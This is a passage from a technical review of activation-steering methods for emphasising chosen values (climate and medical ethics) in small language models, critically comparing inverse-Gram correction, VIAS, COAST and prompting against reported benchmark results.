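Here I is the identity matrix. When β is 0, this is the exact correction. As β grows, the coefficients become proportional to w, which is uncorrected steering at a lower strength. Pan and colleagues calculated the resulting movements for a one-hot social justice request on the 3B model:

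| β | Combined size of coefficients | Accuracy | Technology and economics | Social justice | Future ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.86 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 0.013 | 0.074 | 0.720 | 0.165 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.056 | 0.147 | 0.435 | 0.235 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.077 | 0.136 | 0.234 | 0.175 |

With β = 0.1, the coefficients shrink by more than 40 per cent, and the movement along future ethics is 23 per cent of the movement along social justice, still far below the 87 per cent without correction. With β = 2, the share rises to 75 per cent.

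The researchers tried several values of β on the 8B model, using single-pair directions, 20 questions and two target values. The highest net steering effect was 12.5 per cent, with β = 0 (the exact inverse) and a strength of 20. At a strength of 25, β = 0.1 gave 6.7 per cent and the exact inverse gave 0. At 30, β = 0.5 gave 7.5 per cent and the exact inverse gave −7.9. The results at 25 and 30 contradict the researchers' conclusion that any departure from the exact inverse makes steering worse. With so few questions, however, all of these differences could be noise, so the experiment can't show which β is best.

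A relaxed correction makes most sense when a request combines values whose directions nearly coincide, since people may want related values to rise together. The exact correction needs large opposing coefficients to control such values separately. For a request with weights of 0.5 on both "technology and economics" and "future ethics", the combined size of the coefficients is 3.13, compared with 0.71 for the requested weights. Pan and colleagues suggest choosing β from the cosines between the requested values, but they haven't tested such a rule on generated answers.

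### Contrasts that drop one value

Another approach is to change the examples so that the directions overlap less in the first place. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) tried this for organisational values such as privacy, integrity and innovation. They used PROTECT, a collection of invented workplace scenarios, each labelled with the relevant values from a list of 21. They aimed to make a model's advice comply with all the relevant values, which is a different test from making an answer stress one value more than before.

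They first used a familiar method, in which a model wrote two responses to each scenario, one under a prompt to uphold all the relevant values and one under a prompt to violate them. The direction for a value was the average difference in activations between the two responses, over the scenarios labelled with that value. The 21 directions were almost identical, with average cosines of 0.94 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.91 in Mistral-7B and 0.94 in Phi-3.5-mini. Each was also close to the overall difference between complying and violating. The method makes this overlap likely, because a scenario that involves both privacy and integrity contributes the same pair of responses to both directions.

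Steering directions still overlapped when each scenario was about only one value. Mittal and colleagues generated 50 such scenarios for each value, and the directions still aligned with a general difference between complying with values and violating them.

Value-isolating activation steering (VIAS) compares two prompts that share a scenario but differ by one value. For example, the scenario might involve a manager who wants an intern to develop a promising algorithm using customer data without consulting the privacy team. To build the innovation direction, the first prompt tells the model to uphold privacy, compliance, integrity and innovation, and the second leaves out innovation. Both prompts tell the model to follow values, so subtracting one set of activations from the other should cancel most of the general effect of that instruction.

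The researchers kept a pair only if a judge model found that the first response complied with the target value and the second did not. Both responses also had to comply with at least half of the other values. Of about 2,965 candidate pairs per model, 384 passed for Qwen, 753 for Phi and 803 for Mistral. The filter allows the other values to change between the two responses, so a direction can include other values besides its target.

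The overlap fell sharply in two of the three models. The average absolute cosine, which ignores whether directions point the same way or opposite ways, was 0.09 for Qwen, 0.10 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi. Mittal and colleagues also calculated the effective rank, an estimate of how many independent dimensions the directions occupy:

r = (tr G)² / tr(G²)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For 21 directions, r ranges from 1 if they all coincide to 21 if they are all perpendicular. It rose from 1.13 to 16.5 for Qwen, from 1.19 to 16.1 for Mistral, and from 1.12 to only 3.6 for Phi.

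Some of this separation could be due to noise. Qwen's 384 pairs average about 18 per value, and rare values have fewer. Random errors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular to each other, so noisy estimates can make directions look more distinct than they are. Splitting each value's pairs in half and comparing the two resulting directions would show how much of each direction is reproducible.

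### Whether less overlap improved control

The researchers tested the steered models on 800 scenarios and counted a response as successful only if the judge found that it complied with every relevant value. In the table, a "values prompt" is a list of the scenario's relevant values with an instruction to follow them.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, neutral prompt | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
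| Steering with all-values contrasts | 60.4% | 65.8% | 61.6% |
| VIAS | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Values prompt alone | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| All-values contrasts and values prompt | 67.0% | 72.5% | 57.8% |
| VIAS and values prompt | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

Without a values prompt, VIAS improved on the unsteered model by 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points. On Qwen and Mistral, listing the values in the prompt worked better than steering. Combining the two gave the best result on all three models, but the gain over the prompt alone was statistically significant only for Phi (p = 0.108 for Qwen and 0.054 for Mistral). The conclusions were the same with a second judge model from a different family.

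These comparisons may favour VIAS slightly, because the strengths reported for VIAS with a values prompt are those at which compliance peaked, and the peak scores are the same as the test scores in the table. Phi's large gain appeared at layer 16 but not at layer 27, where probes detected the values best, so choosing a layer by probe score, as Pan and colleagues do, may miss a layer where steering works better.

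The compliance scores are weak evidence about separate control, because the main version of VIAS averages all the retained pairs into one vector and adds that vector in every scenario. Mittal and colleagues also tried combining only the directions relevant to each scenario. Without a values prompt, this version scored 60.2 per cent on Qwen, 65.9 on Mistral and 61.6 on Phi, no better than the single vector on any of them.

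That targeted version also uses Gram–Schmidt to remove the remaining overlap. This procedure takes the directions in order and subtracts from each one whatever it shares with those before it. The researchers started with the values that had the most pairs. The first direction stays intact and later ones lose more, so the result depends on the order, whereas the inverse-Gram correction treats all the directions alike.

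To test control of individual values, Mittal and colleagues steered towards one value at a time on 16 scenarios per value, using a neutral prompt. They divided the average change in compliance with the target value by the average absolute change in compliance with the other values. A ratio well above 1 would indicate selective control. They got −0.53 for Qwen, −0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi. The negative ratios mean that compliance with the target value fell on average.

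They conclude that less overlap doesn't by itself give independent control. Qwen is the clearest example, because its directions were the closest to perpendicular but it had the worst ratio. A direction can be distinct from all the others and still have little effect on the value it is named after. Pan and colleagues' correction can't fix this, since it only recombines the directions it is given.

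The idea could still be useful for climate questions. An operator could compare a prompt asking for accuracy, future ethics and social justice with one asking for only the first two, instead of comparing a social justice persona with a neutral prompt. This should remove much of what all personas share before the correction is applied. It would take more work, because someone would have to check which pairs of answers differ in the intended value.

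### Steering at different layers

Adding each value's direction at a different layer avoids combining them in a single sum. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) found this more promising in Llama 2 than combining the vectors at one layer. But each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so a direction added at layer 8 can still be present when another is added at layer 12, and their effects may still add up.

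Pan and colleagues found little benefit from steering different values at different layers, but neither of their tests was a fair trial. In one, they tried all 24 ways of assigning four values to four layers of the 8B model, and average scores varied by less than a point out of ten. The steering strength was only 3, or about 2 per cent of the activation's length, which is below the level they considered too weak to stand out from noise. In the other, on the 3B model, separating the layers gave a net steering effect of 1.5 per cent. Every request in that test named a single value, so they added only one direction and had no overlap to remove.

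### Protecting other features and training separate spaces

The inverse-Gram correction protects only the values on the list. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to protect everything else the model represents. Their method, COAST, keeps the activation's length fixed, requires a chosen cosine with the target direction, and finds the new activation x that minimises

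(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here h is the original activation and Σ is a matrix calculated from the model's activations on a sample of text. Σ makes the penalty for changes larger along directions where activations are usually large. On Qwen2.5-14B, higher penalties were associated with lower accuracy on six benchmarks. COAST was up to 20 per cent more accurate than standard vector addition at the same rate of steering success.

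This is useful for preserving a model's general abilities, but it may do less to keep values separate. When their clustering failed, Pan and colleagues argued that information about values lies along directions where activations vary little. If activations are also small along those directions, COAST would penalize changes there only slightly. Nguyen and colleagues allow other choices of Σ, so an operator could build Σ from the value directions instead. COAST also handles only one steering direction at a time.

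Training can also separate the values. *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) presents MSRS, which learns one block of directions for each attribute and another block that all attributes share. A learned weighting sets how much of each block to use for a given activation.

MSRS worked better with a shared block than with separate blocks alone, even though the total number of directions was the same. Performance fell again as the shared block took up more of the space. Some of the overlap between steering directions may therefore be useful. If so, a correction that removes nearly all of it would also remove part of the intended effect.

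## How well corrected steering works

Pan and colleagues ran their main test on Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion weights. For each of 200 climate questions, the model wrote one unsteered answer and four steered answers, one towards each value. A judge model compared each steered answer with the unsteered one and chose which stressed each value more. A tie counted as half a win. The net steering effect (NSE) is the steered answer's win rate on the requested value minus its average win rate on the other three. With contrast directions, the inverse-Gram correction raised the NSE from 5.9 to 14.0 per cent, an increase that would be very unlikely by chance alone (p < 0.001).

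The 200 questions were among the 1,255 the researchers used to compute the directions. The overlap probably matters little, since each question contributes less than a thousandth of the average.

### Where the gain came from

| Direction | Correction | Win rate on requested value | Average win rate on other values | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Yes | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |
| Contrast | No | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
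| Principal component (RepE) | Yes | 57.5% | 49.5% | 7.8% |
| Principal component (RepE) | No | 53.3% | 49.6% | 3.7% |
| Single pair (ActAdd) | Yes | 53.4% | 46.9% | 6.4% |
| Single pair (ActAdd) | No | 52.1% | 48.2% | 3.2% |
| Probe | No | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8% |

A win rate of 50 per cent means that steering made no difference on balance. With uncorrected contrast steering, the other three values had an average win rate of 49.4 per cent, so on average they didn't rise. This is surprising for directions with cosines as high as 0.87, and it doesn't fit Pan and colleagues' description of uncorrected steering as raising all values together. The correction hardly changed the win rate on the requested value. Four-fifths of its gain came from lowering the other values below their level in the unsteered answer.

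A zero in the preference vector is supposed to leave a value unchanged, so part of this gain is an overshoot that the NSE counts as success. Some reduction may be unavoidable, because the answers stopped at 256 tokens (roughly 190 words) and using more words on one value leaves fewer for the others.

The results also vary widely between values. When the researchers steered towards social justice with corrected contrast directions, the steered answer won 60.5 per cent of comparisons on social justice and 37.2 per cent on the other values, an NSE of 23.2 per cent. When they steered towards future ethics, it won only 48.8 per cent on future ethics. The NSE was still positive, at 2.7 per cent, because the steered answer won even less often on the other values, at 46.0 per cent. The correction seems to be why steering did not improve the answers on future ethics. The researchers also tally the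 judge's individual votes, separately from the win rates. By that tally, uncorrected steering won 55.0 per cent on that value and corrected steering won 50.9 per cent.

The correction removes nearly the same share of movement from both directions, so overlap alone can't explain the contrast between the two values. Pan and colleagues suggest that the social justice persona produces the most distinctive text. Principal-component directions showed the opposite pattern, with an NSE of 11.2 per cent for future ethics and −5.4 per cent for social justice. The researchers propose choosing the type of direction to suit the value. An operator who did this would need to measure the result on new questions, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

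### Two questions, before and after the correction

One question was how to get a landlord to install better insulation. When the model was steered towards accuracy without correction, its arguments were cost savings, lower energy use and a higher property value. With corrected steering, its advice was for the tenant to check the attic, walls and floors, take photographs as evidence and measure the insulation's R-value (its resistance to heat flow). A model rated both answers from 0 to 5. The corrected answer scored 5 for accuracy, up from 3, and 0 for technology and economics, down from 3.

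The correction had the requested effect, but a tenant might prefer the first answer. Landlords respond to arguments about money, and the corrected answer no longer included any.

For another question, about how pollution in Los Angeles compares with the 1970s, the researchers steered the model towards social justice. The uncorrected answer was a technical comparison of particle concentrations. The corrected answer kept a figure for the fall in unhealthy days but turned to the low-income and minority residents who breathe the worst air. Its social justice rating rose from 0 to 4, while its accuracy rating stayed at 4. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often it succeeds.

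### Stronger steering

Pan and colleagues repeated the comparison at five strengths on 20 questions, and corrected steering did better at all five. At a strength of 45, the correction raised the NSE from 11.7 to 32.7 per cent and lowered the win rate on the other values from 62.7 to 47.3 per cent, as the theory predicts. However, the figures are hard to reconcile with the main experiment. At a strength of 26, corrected steering won 63.3 per cent of comparisons on the other values in this small test and 42.9 per cent in the larger main experiment. Sampling error is unlikely to account for a gap of 20 points.

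The same test gives a rough check on whether corrected vectors work better only because they are longer. If the researchers didn't shorten them, the corrected vectors are on average about 1.8 times as long as the uncorrected ones. Corrected steering at a strength of 20 would then match the length of uncorrected steering at about 35, and it does better, with 13.3 per cent against 7.1 per cent. Corrected steering at 26 would match uncorrected steering at about 45, and it does slightly worse, with 10.4 per cent against 11.7 per cent. Twenty questions are too few to show whether length alone explains the improvement.

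*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses a fairer way to compare directions than giving them all the same nominal strength. It adjusts each direction's strength until it changes the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount, then compares the steering effects. Applying this method to corrected and uncorrected vectors would show which gives more control for the same change in those predictions.

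### Whether probe directions can steer

Pan and colleagues call probe directions "causally inert" and say in their list of limitations that the NSE of these directions is about zero. But they report an NSE of 5.8 per cent on the 3B model, the same as for uncorrected contrast directions. For technology and economics, the probe direction had the highest win rate of any method, with 58.5 per cent of individual votes. When GPT-4o rejudged 50 of the questions, probe directions had an NSE of 8.1 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent under the original judge, and ranked second only to corrected contrast directions.

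The description fits Llama-3.1-8B better, where probe directions scored 0.1 per cent. But uncorrected contrast directions, the usual alternative, scored only about 1 per cent on that model, so the probes were not much worse. The main disadvantage of probe directions is that they have little overlap for the correction to remove. On the 3B model, the correction lowered their score slightly, from 5.6 to 4.3 per cent by individual votes.

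Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Probes and the difference between average activations detected the concepts about equally well, scoring 0.940 and 0.942 respectively on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes were worse at steering, scoring 0.10 out of 2 compared with 0.24 for the average difference. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probe directions detected hallucinations, but steering along them corrected none of the cases in any of the models tested.

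Im and Li found more mixed results in a Llama chat model. They trained classifiers to distinguish answers that showed a behaviour from answers that did not, then steered with the classifier weights. In open-ended answers, the weights worked better than the average difference for three of seven behaviours. For corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, steering towards and away from the behaviour with the weights produced scores 7.6 points apart on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.3 for the average difference. The average difference did better on the other four behaviours and on nearly all the multiple-choice tests.

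A probe's training method may determine whether it can steer a model. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared ordinary least-squares probes with ridge probes, which add a penalty for large weights. The ordinary probes put most of their weight on directions that barely affected the model when changed, while the ridge probes put theirs on directions with strong effects.

A low cosine between a probe and a steering direction is also weak evidence that the model separates detection from control, because many different directions may detect the same property, and any one of them may be nearly perpendicular to the direction that changes behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), two directions each separated fake from real cases almost perfectly but had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. Their cosines with the direction that changes behaviour were 0.12 and −0.06.

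### Larger models

The correction helped less on the two larger models. On Llama-3.1-8B, Pan and colleagues report two sets of results for what they describe as the same 100 questions. In the main text, single-pair directions do best, and the correction raises their NSE from 1.6 to 6.0 per cent. In the appendix, their NSE rises only from 1.9 to 3.3 per cent, and contrast directions do best, rising from 1.2 to 4.0 per cent. The gain for principal-component directions is 3.2 points in the main text but 0.4 in the appendix. The appendix combines two rounds of evaluation and may count votes differently, but the researchers don't explain the discrepancy. Corrected steering does better than uncorrected steering in both versions, but the margins are too small to rank the types of direction.

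On Qwen2.5-7B, with 50 questions, the correction raised the NSE from 2.5 to 7.2 per cent for contrast directions and from 2.9 to 5.4 per cent for single-pair directions. For contrast directions, the whole gain came from a higher win rate on the requested value, which rose from 59.6 to 65.0 per cent. The correction didn't reduce spillover, as contrast steering won 57.1 per cent of comparisons on the values it wasn't meant to affect before the correction and 57.8 per cent after it. On the 3B model, the correction did reduce the other values, although uncorrected steering hadn't raised them.

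After the correction, steering Qwen towards future ethics still raised the other values more than future ethics itself (an NSE of −11.2 per cent). Pan and colleagues conclude that the direction carries too little information about that value. A better method of extracting the direction might help. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found, in tests on three models, that changing only the activations used to build the direction substantially changed the success rate. Activations from just before a model produces the behaviour worked best.

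### Whether overlap predicts the benefit

The researchers also tested other layers, longer lists of values and a second domain. The table gives their results for contrast directions.

| Setting | Questions | Condition number | NSE uncorrected | NSE corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, 3B model, layer 14 | 200 | 24.4 | 5.9% | 14.0% |
| Climate, 3B model, layer 10 | 50 | 33.3 | 5.5% | 8.5% |
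| Climate, 3B model, layer 18 | 50 | 27.8 | 8.0% | 14.1% |
| Climate, 8B model (main text) | 100 | 16.4 | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| Climate, Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 11.8 | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Climate, eight values | 50 | 157.6 | −3.5% | 9.0% |
| Climate, ten values | 50 | 208.7 | −3.4% | 6.7% |
| Climate, twelve values | 50 | 329.7 | 6.0% | 17.8% |
| Medical ethics, four values | 50 | 5.3 | 2.5% | 14.2% |

Corrected steering scores higher in every row, which is the best evidence that the method does something useful. However, the gains do not consistently increase with the overlap between the directions, although they should if the correction works by removing that overlap. The medical directions overlap least and gained 11.7 points, while layer 10 of the 3B model has more overlap than layer 14 and gained only 3.0. Pan and colleagues attribute the smaller effects on the 8B model to its lower overlap, but the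 medical result contradicts this explanation.

Three-quarters of the medical gain comes from one value, evidence, whose NSE rose from −2.7 to 32.6 per cent. Autonomy rose from −8.6 to 4.5 per cent, distributive ethics changed little, and care duties fell from 10.3 to 5.7 per cent. The researchers explain that evidence overlaps least with the other values, so the correction can act on it with little interference. But the correction changes a direction less when it overlaps less with the others, and leaves it unchanged if it is perpendicular to all of them. The evidence direction's low overlap therefore makes it harder to credit a gain of 35 points to the removal of overlap.

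### Eight to twelve values

The tests with longer lists of values still requested one value at a time, so uncorrected steering added only one direction to the activations. Pan and colleagues attribute its poor scores with eight and ten values to interference between combined directions, but uncorrected steering combined no directions in these tests. Its score can change with the length of the list only because the judge compares the answers on different values, or because the questions or persona prompts differ.

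Accuracy is an example of how large these changes were. Uncorrected steering towards accuracy had an NSE of about 9 per cent with four values on the list, but −33.4 per cent with eight, which means that the other seven values gained far more than accuracy did. The correction raised the eight-value figure to −3.7 per cent, a large improvement, though accuracy still gained slightly less than the other seven.

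Corrected steering worked well for some of the separate values. On the list of eight, steering towards present equity had an NSE of 36.0 per cent, up from 6.0, and technological optimism reached 26.0 per cent. With all twelve candidates, the average was 17.8 per cent, higher than with the four merged dimensions. Averages over different lists aren't strictly comparable, since each list has its own set of other values, but they suggest that corrected steering didn't require merging the candidates. An advocate who cares about fair distribution but not about freedom from regulation could perhaps have had a separate direction.

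### Questions that already involve the value

Corrected contrast steering worked much better when a question already concerned the requested value. The average NSE was 21.5 per cent on questions with a yes label for that value and 8.2 per cent on the rest. The figures were 37.0 and 15.7 per cent for social justice, and 27.7 and 5.4 per cent for technology and economics.

Pan and colleagues conclude that steering amplifies what is present in the question. A simpler explanation would be that some questions leave more room to express the value than others. For example, an answer about where to build a nuclear plant can include a lot about the people nearby, but an answer about how a heat pump works can't without changing the subject. Whichever explanation is right, an operator could avoid some disruption by steering only when the question involves the value, as Jin and colleagues' ConVA does.

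### Requests for several values

Preference vectors are most useful for requesting several values at once, but the evidence is weakest for this use. Pan and colleagues tested six such requests on the 3B model with 100 questions each. One request asked for all four values equally, which left no other values for comparison. Across the other five, the NSE averaged −2.6 per cent without the correction and 1.9 per cent with it. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.9 to 11.1 points).

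They then tested two more pairs of values on 50 questions each. The table arranges all five pairs by the cosine between the requested directions.

| Requested pair | Cosine | NSE uncorrected | NSE corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, social justice | 0.54 | −5.0% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy, future ethics | 0.55 | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy, technology and economics | 0.62 | −0.5% | 5.5% |
| Technology and economics, future ethics | 0.76 | 0.5% | −1.3% |
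| Social justice, future ethics | 0.87 | 15.5% | 3.5% |

The correction helped the three pairs with cosines up to 0.62 and hurt the two with cosines of 0.76 and 0.87. For social justice and future ethics, uncorrected steering was better by 12 points, so someone who wants attention to both poor communities today and later generations would be better served without the correction. This weakens the researchers' advice to give two related values positive weights when both should rise.

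Pan and colleagues also measured how well the pattern of changes matched the request. They gave each requested value +1 and each of the others −1, then took the cosine between this pattern and the changes in win rate, which does not depend on the overall size of the changes. The average cosine was −0.30 for uncorrected steering and 0.28 for corrected steering, and correction improved it in five of the six requests. A written instruction scored 0.58 and also had the highest average NSE, at 6.2 per cent.

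Each of these requests gave equal weight to the values it named, which the instruction stated accurately as "equal emphasis". Nobody tested (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), the researchers' example of a preference that words can't easily express, so there is no evidence yet that the model responds to the ratio between two weights.

### The cost to the writing

The researchers measured quality on 50 questions with contrast directions, which need the largest corrections. GPT-4o rated fluency from 1 to 5, and its average rating was 4.16 for unsteered answers, 3.98 for uncorrected steering and 4.00 for corrected steering. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to the words of a text, averaged 2.27 for unsteered answers, 2.48 for uncorrected steering and 2.60 for corrected steering. Both kinds of steering therefore leave the prose readable, though steering raises perplexity slightly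 and the correction raises it a little more. Neither measure would detect a false statement in a fluent answer.

Adding vectors did much less damage than two alternatives that Pan and colleagues tried on the 8B model. Conceptors, which project activations onto or away from a learned region, lowered the requested value by 0.17 points out of ten in the best of 211 configurations, and stronger settings made the text incoherent. Contrastive decoding, which favours words that are more likely under a value prompt than under a neutral one without changing the activations, produced strings of repeated fragments.

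### Compared with a written instruction

Pan and colleagues compared corrected steering with a plain one-sentence system prompt telling the model to emphasize a value, using the same 200 questions. The prompt had an NSE of 16.9 per cent and steering 14.0, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.23). The prompt was clearly better for technology and economics, at 25.6 against 14.3 per cent. Steering did better on social justice, though not significantly. In this comparison, the prompted model sampled its words at random and had a lower length limit, whereas the steered model always chose the most likely word.

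Better wording made prompts much stronger. On a subset of 50 questions, the plain sentence scored 12.6 per cent, a version that described the value scored 21.5, and a persona scored 29.2. Corrected steering scored 15.3 per cent on the same questions. The researchers present this sensitivity to wording as a weakness of prompts, and it is one for a service that needs predictable behaviour. But somebody willing to try three phrasings could get almost twice the effect of steering. Contrast directions come from persona prompts, so much of a persona's effect is apparently lost when the method reduces it to one vector at one layer.

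Instructions slightly lowered the values that weren't requested. Win rates on those values were between 44 and 49 per cent for the three phrasings, compared with 42.5 per cent under corrected steering, which lowered them more. Pan and colleagues' figures therefore don't support their claim that instructions raise other values along with the requested one.

The two methods worked best together. The next table shows results on 100 questions, using the plain instruction.

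| Method | NSE | Median perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering or instruction | – | 2.19 | 4.15 |
| Instruction | 17.1% | 2.32 | 4.03 |
| Corrected steering, strength 26 | 12.9% | 2.48 | 3.97 |
| Instruction and steering, strength 26 | 37.3% | 2.79 | 4.01 |
| Instruction and steering, strength 13 | 27.7% | 2.49 | 3.99 |

At full strength, combining the instruction with corrected steering had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, though it also raised perplexity. At half strength, the combination had twice the effect of steering alone, with almost identical quality scores. But the persona prompt alone reached 29.2 per cent without access to activations, and the published comparison doesn't include a persona combined with steering. It also leaves out the instruction with uncorrected steering, so it doesn't show how much the correction contributes to the combination.

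The remaining argument for numerical weights is finer control, but prompts can express degrees too. *VALUEFLOW* tests ten models with prompts at four levels of intensity, from strongly rejecting a value to strongly valuing it.

### Prompting and steering in other studies

In *AxBench*, prompting outperformed the other methods by a wide margin. Wu and colleagues had a judge give each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero. Prompts scored 0.89 on average, fine-tuning methods between 0.62 and 0.74, and steering with the difference between average activations 0.24. Stronger steering always made the models worse at following the user's instruction.

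The near-tie in the climate study looks different from this, but that study's closest equivalent to the 0.24 in *AxBench* is uncorrected contrast steering, which scored 5.9 per cent against 16.9 per cent for the plain instruction. The two studies agree fairly well on that comparison. Their tasks also differ, because many *AxBench* concepts concern particular words or narrow topics that the model has to fit into answers to unrelated requests.

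How well steering compares with prompting seems to depend on how specific the request is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested requests at three levels of detail and found prompting better overall. Steering could match or beat prompting at the broadest level but fell well behind at the two finer ones. A request to stress social justice is broad, so steering may work best there. The environmental justice advocate's actual concern, whether plants end up next to marginalised communities, is much narrower, so steering may work less well for it.

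*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) examines why steering tends to do worse than prompting. A prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte trained small models to imitate a prompt's effect by setting the steering strength for each token. These models outperformed existing steering methods and compared well with prompting on *AxBench*. This method requires training, which the climate pipeline was designed to avoid.

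*AxBench* also found poor results for sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that people can try to interpret. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute this in *Steering LLMs?*. They use labelled examples to choose the features and score close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. LoRA scored 0.62 in the original comparison, so their method still does worse than prompting. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) also describes prompting as a strong baseline that often gives more control for the same loss of quality.

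The climate and medical results all come from small open-weight models, the largest with about eight billion parameters. Prompting may benefit more from model size than steering does. In *AxBench*, the average score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the two-billion-parameter Gemma model to 1.07 on the nine-billion one, while the score for steering with the average difference stayed at 0.24. In the climate study, the correction added 8.1 points on the 3B model but only 2.4 and 4.7 on the two larger ones. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and no one has tested the correction on a model large enough to show whether the gain keeps shrinking.

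## Whether the dimensions match what stakeholders want

The net steering effect measures whether steering raises the emphasis on a requested value more than on the others. It doesn't measure whether the environmental justice advocate would rather have the steered answer. For that, the dimensions have to meet three conditions:

- Coverage: the list includes what people would ask for.
- Understanding: people take each dimension to mean what the system means by it.
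- Satisfaction: raising a dimension gives people the kind of answer they wanted.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Coverage fails when a minister worried about imported gas has no dimension to raise. Understanding fails when an economist raises the technology and economics dimension to get a comparison of costs and instead gets optimism about new reactors. The tenant's answer gained instructions for inspecting the attic but lost the arguments about money, so the tenant got the requested emphasis and may still be less satisfied.

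Pan and colleagues don't test any of the three with stakeholders. The economist, the advocate and the ethicist are illustrations, and the researchers chose every preference vector themselves. People took part only in a check of the judge model. They read two answers and chose the one that emphasized a named value more, but were not asked which answer they would want.

That check has some bearing on understanding, because the annotators followed the same instruction as the judge and agreed moderately well with its labels (a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the researchers excluded one of the five annotators, whose labels had almost no correlation with the judge's or the other annotators'. That person may have been careless, but in a study of understanding, a reader who consistently takes "social justice" to mean something else would be a finding.

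### Agreement with Schwartz's theory

Pan and colleagues compare their dimensions with established theories but offer no evidence from stakeholders. They match accuracy to self-direction and achievement in Schwartz's theory, and social justice to universalism and benevolence. They also match future ethics to ideas from environmental ethics, and technology and economics to cost-benefit reasoning. They write that the dimensions align with these frameworks "without being designed to" and count this as validation.

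The comparison was almost certain to show a match, because the researchers drew their candidates from these frameworks and used fit with them to guide the grouping. The matches they offer for two of the four dimensions come from outside Schwartz's theory.

The match between accuracy and self-direction is also strained. Self-direction in Schwartz's theory means independent thought and action, so the closest candidate is liberty, which the researchers describe as individual autonomy and freedom from regulation. But they put liberty in the dimension they match to universalism and benevolence. Even a much better match would show only that the researchers' list resembles the psychologists' lists, not that any of these lists contains what people want from an answer about climate policy.

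### Someone who wants liberty stressed

Suppose a homeowner thinks climate policy interferes too much with what people do on their own property, and wants answers to take that concern seriously. Liberty was on the starting list, and the labelling model found it in about 143 of the climate questions. In all but about 15 of these, the model also found present equity, care or procedural fairness, so liberty ended up under social justice.

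Pan and colleagues describe the social justice group as particularly robust because removing any one member changes few labels. Removing liberty, for example, would leave 98.8 per cent of the social justice labels the same. For the homeowner, this means that liberty has almost no influence on the dimension that is supposed to include it.

The closest the homeowner can come to requesting liberty is to request social justice, with (0, 0, 1, 0). In the written-prompt test, the persona for that dimension is an environmental justice advocate who argues for equity, and the plain instruction specifies "social equity and fairness". Neither mentions freedom. If the persona behind the steering direction is similar, the homeowner will get an answer in favor of something other than liberty, and possibly in favor of more regulation.

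One of the researchers' examples suggests how stakeholders could disagree about whether the correction improves an answer. The question was how a privatised society would handle disputes over air and water. When steered towards social justice without the correction, the model discussed disputes with regulatory agencies and air as a commodity that people could buy and sell. With the correction, it discussed low-income communities and communities of colour without access to clean air and water. The answer's social justice rating rose from 3 to 5 out of 5, and the researchers present the change as an improvement. It is an improvement for an environmental justice advocate, but someone who wanted to know whether private property could replace regulation would probably prefer the first answer.

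A negative weight on social justice wouldn't help either, since the homeowner may have nothing against poor communities. It would push the answer away from equity without pushing it towards liberty.

The obvious remedy is to give liberty its own direction. The researchers did this when they tested all twelve candidates, and corrected steering worked well on average, but they don't report the result for liberty. In medical ethics, the same merging procedure kept autonomy as a separate dimension. A patient can therefore ask for more attention to personal choice but a homeowner can't, regardless of how much either cares about it.

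### Finding controls in the model's own variation

A direct test of coverage would compare a system's dimensions with requests that people make in their own words. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) reports such a test for writing style. DimSteer is a writing tool that displays sliders beside a draft. Each slider steers the model along a direction that the system found automatically for that prompt.

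The system has Qwen3.5-4B write 30 completions of the same prompt. It averages each completion's activations at layer 21 over all the generated tokens, which gives 30 vectors. It then subtracts their mean and keeps the first three principal components, the directions along which the completions differ most. A second language model reads completions from both ends of each component, names the component in one or two words, and decides which end has more of the named property. If two names are nearly the same, the system drops the component that explains less of the variation.

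Pan and colleagues clustered activations from different questions, and the clusters mostly reflected the form of the question. DimSteer keeps the prompt fixed, so the form of the question can't vary and the largest differences are between answers.

Moving the sliders changes the activation to

h' = h + ‖h‖ Σ α_k v_k

where each α_k ranges from −1.5 to 1.5. At its limit, a single slider adds a vector one and a half times as long as the activation, about ten times the proportion that Pan and colleagues use. People can also type in a control of their own, and the system then computes a contrast direction for it.

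### Precision and recall against people's requests

Mallavarapu and Gu rely on their earlier test of the same discovery method. Eight annotators wrote 245 requests for stylistic controls across 20 prompts, without a list to choose from. The researchers compared these requests with the top two components for each prompt and counted a match when the similarity in meaning reached 0.65. Precision was 72.8 per cent and recall was 43.6 per cent.

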